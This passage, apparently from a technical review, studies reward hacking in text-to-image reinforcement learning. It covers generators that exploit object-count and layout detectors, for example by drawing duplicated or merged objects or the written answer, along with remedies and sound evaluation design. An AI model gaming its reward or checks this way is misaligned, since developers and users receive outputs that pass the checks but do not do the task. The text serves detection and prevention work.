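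Whether this counts as "reward hacking" depends partly on the definition. The researchers treat a rise in the rewarded score alongside a fall in others as direct evidence of hacking. But a falling Aesthetic Score may only show that the two scores measure different things. Showing that the model exploited the detector would require an independent count or check of positions. VQAScore comes closest to such a check, and it stayed roughly flat, but it also barely changed when counts improved greatly in the steering tests by Yoon and colleagues. The duplicated and merged objects are stronger evidence because they could produce false counts, though the study doesn't report how many of the detector's passes depended on them.

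It is also unclear how many of the faults training caused. A separate score for such faults didn't rise meaningfully under any of the rewards, so training failed to remove them, but it may not have introduced them.

### Better scores elsewhere after training on the detector

The same study includes results that sit awkwardly with its account of the detector reward. WISE is a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge, such as which food belongs to the Mid-Autumn Festival, and GPT-4o judges the pictures. Training on Grounding DINO changed the scores as follows:

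| WISE | 1 billion, before | 1 billion, after | 7 billion, before | 7 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the prompt | 0.242 | 0.291 | 0.434 | 0.445 |
| Realism | 0.355 | 0.410 | 0.547 | 0.517 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.379 | 0.440 | 0.553 | 0.544 |
| Weighted total | 0.278 | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The smaller model improved on every part of an independent test, including realism and aesthetic quality. On a second benchmark with other judges, its score for perceived quality rose from 0.406 to 0.423, and its score for matching the prompt rose from 0.506 to 0.537. The larger model became slightly more consistent but less realistic, so its total score did not change. An Aesthetic Score that ignores the prompt fell for the smaller model, although GPT-4o rated its pictures as more attractive. Whether detector training appears to damage the pictures therefore depends on the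 generator's size and the judge.

A higher total on WISE doesn't show that the model learned about objects from the detector, either. In *IRIS*, Chen and colleagues trained the same generator with a reward that uses no detector or other outside judge. The reward favours outputs the generator is less certain about, because very certain models tend to draw plain, uniform pictures. The smaller model's total rose to 0.376, above the 0.329 from detector training. Much of the detector's benefit on WISE could therefore come from effects of reinforcement learning that have little to do with checking objects. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training prompts.

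Chen and colleagues argue that external rewards confine a model to the narrow domain each one covers. Their results for the smaller model fit this argument, but those for the larger model support it less. On the larger model, their method scored 0.471, almost the same as the 0.469 from the detector reward and below both ORM (0.485) and the combination of HPS and Grounding DINO (0.516).

### Other recent evidence

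Liu and colleagues found that image quality fell without the penalty, but this doesn't always happen. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) also trained on the GenEval reward without a penalty, using a generator that works on discrete codes. On DrawBench, five other scores improved and only the Aesthetic Score fell, by a small amount. Both the generator and the training method differ from those in *Flow-GRPO*, so the reason for the better result is uncertain. As in the earlier study, these scores indicate that the pictures still look good, not that their counts are right.

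Human judgments give reason for caution about such automatic checks. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after Flow-GRPO training. People rated image quality lower after training with PickScore as the reward, and rated both quality and aesthetics lower after training with a reward for legible text. The paper describes GenEval as a similarly narrow reward that is prone to hacking, but its human comparisons of Flow-GRPO cover only the other two rewards. Mao and colleagues also say that a divergence penalty reduces hacking but lowers performance. Liu and colleagues found that, for GenEval, the penalty lengthened training but did not lower the score.

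Developers have also begun to train on box layouts. *Think, Plan, Paint* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a system that plans boxes before it draws. In the last stage of training, a detector finds the objects in the picture, and the reward combines precision (the share of detected objects that match a planned box) and recall (the share of planned boxes that have a matching object). If the plan has two dogs and the picture has three, two of them in the right places, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.8. A reward based on recall alone would be 1, so extra dogs would not lower it and could raise the chance of a match.

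ATLAS adds four other rewards, including ones for counting and picture quality, so that satisfying the layout detector alone isn't enough. On T2I-CompBench, the smaller version of ATLAS scored 83.4 for numbers and 86.0 for spatial relations, compared with 70.8 and 78.3 for the model it was built from. These gains can't be credited to the detector reward, because ATLAS first learned from millions of examples. The judge, Qwen3-VL, didn't supply the layout reward, but it wasn't fully independent of the system because it had annotated the layouts in the training examples.

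GenEval 2 has also become a reward. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) generated 20,000 training prompts from the benchmark's templates and tested on its 800 official prompts. Ordinary Flow-GRPO training, with GenEval 2 as one of several rewards, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium to 39.9 and a version of FLUX.2-klein to 46.8. In the original GenEval 2 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 on whole prompts. If both papers use the same average, a small trained model appears to beat Gemini on the test, and the same doubt applies as with the older GenEval. *Flow-DPPO* also tested its models on ordinary users' prompts, but it scored those images with CLIPScore, PickScore and HPS, none of which counts objects.

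The judge in GenEval 2 is a visual question-answering model, as LLaVA was in 2023, so it might again reward a picture that contains the written answer to a question such as "How many bicycles are in the image?" The published scores don't show that this has happened. But *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that the prompt never requested, and its training includes a separate check for such text.

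## What makes a reward harder to game and a result easier to trust?

Most remedies for reward hacking either limit how far a generator can move from its original behaviour or change the reward so that the generator gains less from the judge's errors. Developers have tested these remedies more often on how images look than on whether object counts and positions are right.

### Staying close to the original model

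The divergence term in the steering objective limits how much more common any kind of picture can become, but the limit depends on the term's weight, $\alpha$. With an mIoU reward and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit was a factor of about 22,000. Oh and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.02$ for layouts, which raises it to $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. For counts they used $\alpha = 0.03$. If T2ICount's count differs from the prompt's by one object in one picture and by two in another, the formula favours the first by a factor of $e^{1/0.03}$, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$. At these settings, the term hardly restrains a sampler that has found an error to exploit. A larger $\alpha$ would restrain it more but also keep more of the original model's wrong counts.

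A penalty during training has a similar drawback. Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO on a reward for legible text. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91 without the penalty but only to 0.80 with it. With PickScore as the reward, the penalty cut the gain from 1.12 points to 0.14. But Liu and colleagues found that on GenEval the penalty only lengthened training. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference, since a large penalty limits the model's improvement and a small one doesn't prevent reward hacking.

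Kim, Kim and Park (2025) point out in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* that a penalised model can still lose variety. Suppose the ideal steered distribution shows apples in a bowl half the time and apples on a tree the other half. A model that draws only bowls diverges from this ideal by $\log 2$, or 0.69, which lowers its objective by $0.69\alpha$. At a penalty weight of $\alpha = 0.02$, the difference is 0.014, so the objective only weakly favours bringing the trees back. In their tests with an aesthetic reward, a model trained with the penalty still had low diversity and scored poorly on other preference models.

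Developers can also stop training early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that this halts training before the pictures collapse but leaves the causes of hacking in place. Early stopping also requires a held-out measure to show when to stop, and that measure no longer gives an unbiased final score once a developer has used it to choose the stopping point.

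### Phasing in the reward

DAS, the sampler by Kim, Kim and Park, uses a technique called tempering. Early in sampling, when the counter's scores are least reliable, selecting at full strength favours candidates that it happens to overrate. DAS multiplies the reward by a factor that grows from 0 to 1. After $k$ denoising steps it is

$$\lambda_k = \min\big(1,\,(1+\gamma)^k - 1\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.008$, the factor is 0.08 after 10 steps and 0.43 after 45, and it reaches 1 just before step 90.

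With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an aesthetic reward, the sampler without tempering produced pictures that scored low on ImageReward, even with 32 candidates. With tempering, 4 or 8 candidates were enough for high scores on both the aesthetic reward and ImageReward. Kim, Kim and Park also prove that tempering never raises an upper bound on the sampler's variance, although reducing that bound doesn't guarantee a lower variance.

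The benefit doesn't carry over to layouts. TDS, essentially the same sampler without tempering, had the higher held-out mIoU in all three available comparisons, two by Yoon and colleagues and one by Oh and colleagues. For counts, tempering lowered CountGD's error on FLUX but raised it on SANA-Sprint.

The number of steps may explain this. Oh and colleagues ran only 25, so a weak start leaves few steps at full strength, and by then the generator has often fixed the arrangement of objects. Their generator's estimates are also fairly clear from the start, so tempering has less to correct.

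### Adding more rewards

A second reward helps if images that exploit one reward score badly on the other. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which a gain on one reward can still outweigh a loss on the other. For example, if a false tenth apple raises the count reward by 0.1 and lowers a quality reward by 0.05, drawing it still raises the total reward when the weights are equal.

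Results for combined rewards vary widely. When Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore and legible text together, text accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore ended slightly below the untrained model's (21.60 against 21.70). *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* compared several combinations on FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose between pictures from the trained and untrained models. The model trained with a published recipe that included PickScore, HPS, CLIPScore and, in one stage, GenEval won only 29.0% of comparisons. Training on a preference model alone gave a win rate of 50.7%. Adding a checklist of questions about the prompt raised this to 58.9%, and also penalising unrequested additions raised it to 64.2% when the penalty applied only to prompts that called for strict obedience.

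*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* proposes adding a reward for the absence of visible faults. This reward, ArtifactReward, asks the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The method needed only about 200 labelled images because it improved the model's instructions without changing its weights. A program collects images the model misjudges, has a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the instructions, and keeps the versions that best predict the labels.

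In the study's 202 pairs of sound and faulty pictures, ArtifactReward picked the sound picture 80% of the time, counting ties as half correct, compared with 58% for Grounding DINO. In one pair for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Grounding DINO gave both pictures the maximum score, while ArtifactReward gave the sound one 0.84 and the faulty one 0.48.

The table gives WISE totals for the Janus-Pro generator with one and seven billion parameters. Without training, the totals were 0.278 and 0.469.

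| Reward | 1 billion | 1 billion, with ArtifactReward | 7 billion | 7 billion, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| Those two, ORM and a VQA model | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

ArtifactReward improved every total, mostly by improving realism. With Grounding DINO as the main reward, realism rose from 0.410 to 0.555 on the smaller generator, while consistency with the prompt rose only from 0.291 to 0.315. These scores came from GPT-4o rather than people, and they don't include separate results for counts. ArtifactReward may discourage half-formed apples, but it has no reason to penalize six well-drawn apples when the prompt asks for seven. It is also another reward in a weighted sum, so a generator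 could learn to exploit its errors too.

### Correcting the judge during training

The adversarial method of Mao and colleagues retrains the reward model as the generator changes. The reward model learns to give high scores to reference images and low scores to the generator's current images. If training has pushed the generator towards garish colours that the reward model overrates, the reward model learns to score those images low. With PickScore, this retraining starts only when the generator's images score higher on average than the reference images, which the researchers treat as a sign of reward hacking.

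The resulting model had nearly the same PickScore as one trained with ordinary Flow-GRPO (22.78 against 22.82), but twelve expert raters preferred its image quality in 70.0% of comparisons on 100 prompts. Even if the raters agreed so closely that each prompt counted as only one vote, the standard error would be under 5 points, so the preference is clear.

Adversarial retraining doesn't work directly on GenEval, because its rules are fixed and there is nothing to retrain. For rewards with fixed rules, Mao and colleagues instead propose adding the CLIP similarity between each picture and a reference image. When they tested this on generating legible text, raters preferred the results for aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons. This supports the combined reward but isn't evidence for adversarial retraining.

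Adversarial training with DINOv2, an image encoder that is not a detector, raised the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69. The gain is much smaller than Flow-GRPO's, but training didn't use GenEval's detector as the reward, so it didn't directly encourage the model to exploit the detector's errors.

Qwen-Image generated the reference images, and Yue and Vance found that it usually gets the count wrong when a prompt asks for more than ten objects. Most reference images for such prompts would therefore train the reward model to score a wrong count as correct. A developer could avoid this by having people count the objects in the reference images first, or by retraining a counter on human counts of the generator's current pictures.

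*SpatialReward* (2026) presents a reward model built to check spatial relations. The paper reports that images are more spatially correct with this model than with existing reward models, with no loss of quality. Because the paper also introduces the benchmark for these relations, its comparisons with human judgments are more independent evidence than its benchmark scores.

### Checks for known exploits

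Once developers have seen how a model exploits a reward, they can check for that behaviour. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* examines 205 failures of a trained model. The two recurring faults were garbled text that nobody had requested and photorealism where the prompt specified another style. Qwen3.6-27B then checked for these faults during a new training run.

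The checks act as a veto on the preference reward. Let $z$ be a picture's preference score relative to the batch average, and let $v$ be 1 if a check finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The score becomes

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If a picture fails the check, a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. Passing the check adds nothing to the score, so the model can't raise its reward merely by passing.

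With the researchers' own preference model, the veto version won 63.5% of comparisons with the untrained generator, while the version that added the checks to the reward as ordinary bonuses won 52.6%. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%.

The veto is clearly a better way to use the checks, but the same recipe without any checks won 64.2%. The model trained with the veto and the one trained without checks failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights gave a model that won 66.0%. On a public leaderboard based on human votes, the averaged model scored 69 Elo points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The model trained without checks scored 57 points above the original, and the 12-point difference between the two is within the margin of error. The study used only one random seed.

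An equivalent check for counts could cancel the reward for pictures that show the requested number as text or contain faint traces of extra objects, but it would catch only exploits that someone has already noticed.

| Remedy | Tested with a count or layout reward? | Evidence on counts or positions from another judge |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence penalty | Yes, GenEval | Better positions and counts on T2I-CompBench++ after training |
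| Tempering | Yes, T2ICount and Grounding DINO | Worse layouts, mixed counts |
| HPS added to Grounding DINO | Yes | VQAScore showed no consistent rise |
| ArtifactReward | Yes, Grounding DINO | None specific to counts or positions |
| Adversarial reward | No, only PickScore and DINOv2 | GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.69 with DINOv2 |
| Veto on known exploits | No, only preference and prompt-matching rewards | None |

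### When is a held-out measure independent?

A held-out counter is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the counter used as the reward. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures for "ten apples", of which 200 are right. The seen counter and the held-out counter each pass all 200, and each also passes 160 of the 800 wrong pictures. Before any selection, both therefore report an accuracy of 36%. The program then keeps the 360 pictures that the seen counter passes. Only 200 of them, or 56%, are right, but the held-out accuracy depends on how many errors the counters share:

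| Wrong pictures kept that the held-out counter also passes | Held-out accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 160 (separate errors) | 64% | 56% |
| 96 of 160 (partly shared errors) | 82% | 56% |
| 160 of 160 (identical errors) | 100% | 56% |

If the two counters make separate errors, a tester who knows that the held-out counter passes 20% of wrong pictures can recover the true figure, since $(0.644 - 0.2)/0.8 \approx 0.56$. If they share some errors, the same correction gives 78%. Close agreement between two counters can therefore mean that both are right or that they are wrong about the same pictures.

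Detectors trained on the same photographs are likely to share errors because they learn the same labelling conventions and have the same gaps in their training data. If neither was trained on pictures of apples that melt into a tablecloth, both may count them. Starting from the same model has a similar effect. CountGD, for example, is built on Grounding DINO, so it would be a poor check on pictures steered with that detector. PickScore and HPS likewise are both versions of CLIP that their developers trained further on human preferences.

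Multimodal judges can also disagree about which method is better. In the rubric study, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the model trained with the researchers' preference model had a win rate of 64.2%, against 58.1% for the one trained with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rates were 56.1% and 61.1%, respectively.

People make mistakes too, but they didn't learn to recognise objects from the detector's training set. Their counts are most useful if they see neither the prompt nor the name of the method, and can mark a picture as uncountable. Human counts can also be used to measure how often two automatic counters make the same mistake. If each counter passes 20% of the pictures that people mark as wrong, both would pass 4% of them if their errors were independent ($0.2 \times 0.2$). Partly shared errors could raise this to 12%.

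### Designing a sound test

Suppose a developer claims that steering with T2ICount helps a generator draw the requested number of objects. The test should begin with unsteered pictures for the same prompts, scored by both T2ICount and a held-out counter. Without this baseline, a held-out accuracy of 32.5% could reflect a large improvement or none. A best-of-N run with the same computing budget would also show whether steering helps beyond the extra compute it uses.

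The held-out counter should differ from T2ICount in both training data and design. CountGD differs only in design, so a counter not trained on FSC-147 would be a stronger check. For layouts, the equivalent is a detector trained on different photographs. People should then count the objects in a random sample of pictures from each method, including the unsteered one. Checking only the pictures on which the counters disagree would miss the errors they share.

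The results should include both exact accuracy and MAE, because a method can improve one while worsening the other. Layout results should likewise include a second metric alongside mIoU, such as the share of requested objects that appear at all. ImageReward or human quality ratings can show whether improving the counts made the images worse.

Testing at several levels of optimization is more informative than a single final score. A developer could use 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates, or save the model at several points in training, and plot the seen score, the held-out score and the human count. The developer should stop when accuracy by human count no longer improves, even if the seen score is still rising.

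The developer should choose the number of steps, the temperatures and the stopping point on separate prompts, because choosing them on the test prompts inflates the result. The rubric study reports the best of five saved versions of each model, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts used to calculate the reported win rate. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. If the five versions were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best would look about 1.8 points too good on average. That error is much smaller than the veto's 11-point lead over bonuses, but larger than the 0.7-point difference between training with and without the checks. The human votes on the leaderboard came later and don't have this problem.

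### How many pictures are enough?

In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, the best method produced the exact count in 13 of 40 pictures, according to CountGD. The standard error of this accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{40}} \approx 0.074$$

or about 7 points. For the difference between two methods with similar accuracy, it is about 10 points, so a lead of less than 20 points could easily be chance.

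To plan a larger test, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two methods' true accuracies. The number of pictures needed per method is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True accuracies | Difference | Pictures per method |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% and 52.5% | 20 points | 92 |
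| 32.5% and 42.5% | 10 points | 364 |
| 32.5% and 37.5% | 5 points | 1,425 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1,562 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 432 |

Detecting a 5-point difference at the accuracy found by Yoon and colleagues therefore takes about 36 times as many pictures as they used.

Running both methods on the same prompts and seeds can reduce this number, because only prompts where one succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. If only the first method is right on 15% of prompts and only the second is right on 10%, about 780 pairs are enough.

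Generating several pictures per prompt increases the total number needed, because pictures of the same scene tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ pictures per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the total grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Oh and colleagues generated three pictures for each of 20 count prompts. If $\rho$ were 0.5, their 60 pictures would give only as much information as 30 independent ones. A fixed number of pictures is usually better spread over more prompts, with fewer pictures for each.

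Comparing methods by mean absolute error (MAE) can take fewer pictures. If the absolute errors have a standard deviation of 4 objects, about 250 pictures per method are enough to detect a difference of one object in MAE. A few very large errors would increase the standard deviation and therefore the number of pictures needed.

Having people count 1,425 pictures per method is expensive, so a tester might run an automatic counter on many thousands of pictures and use a smaller human sample to correct its average. How much smaller depends on how often the counter agrees with people. At 85% agreement, with errors equally common in both directions, people still need to check about 940 pictures per method to detect a 5-point difference. At 95% agreement, they need to check about 310.
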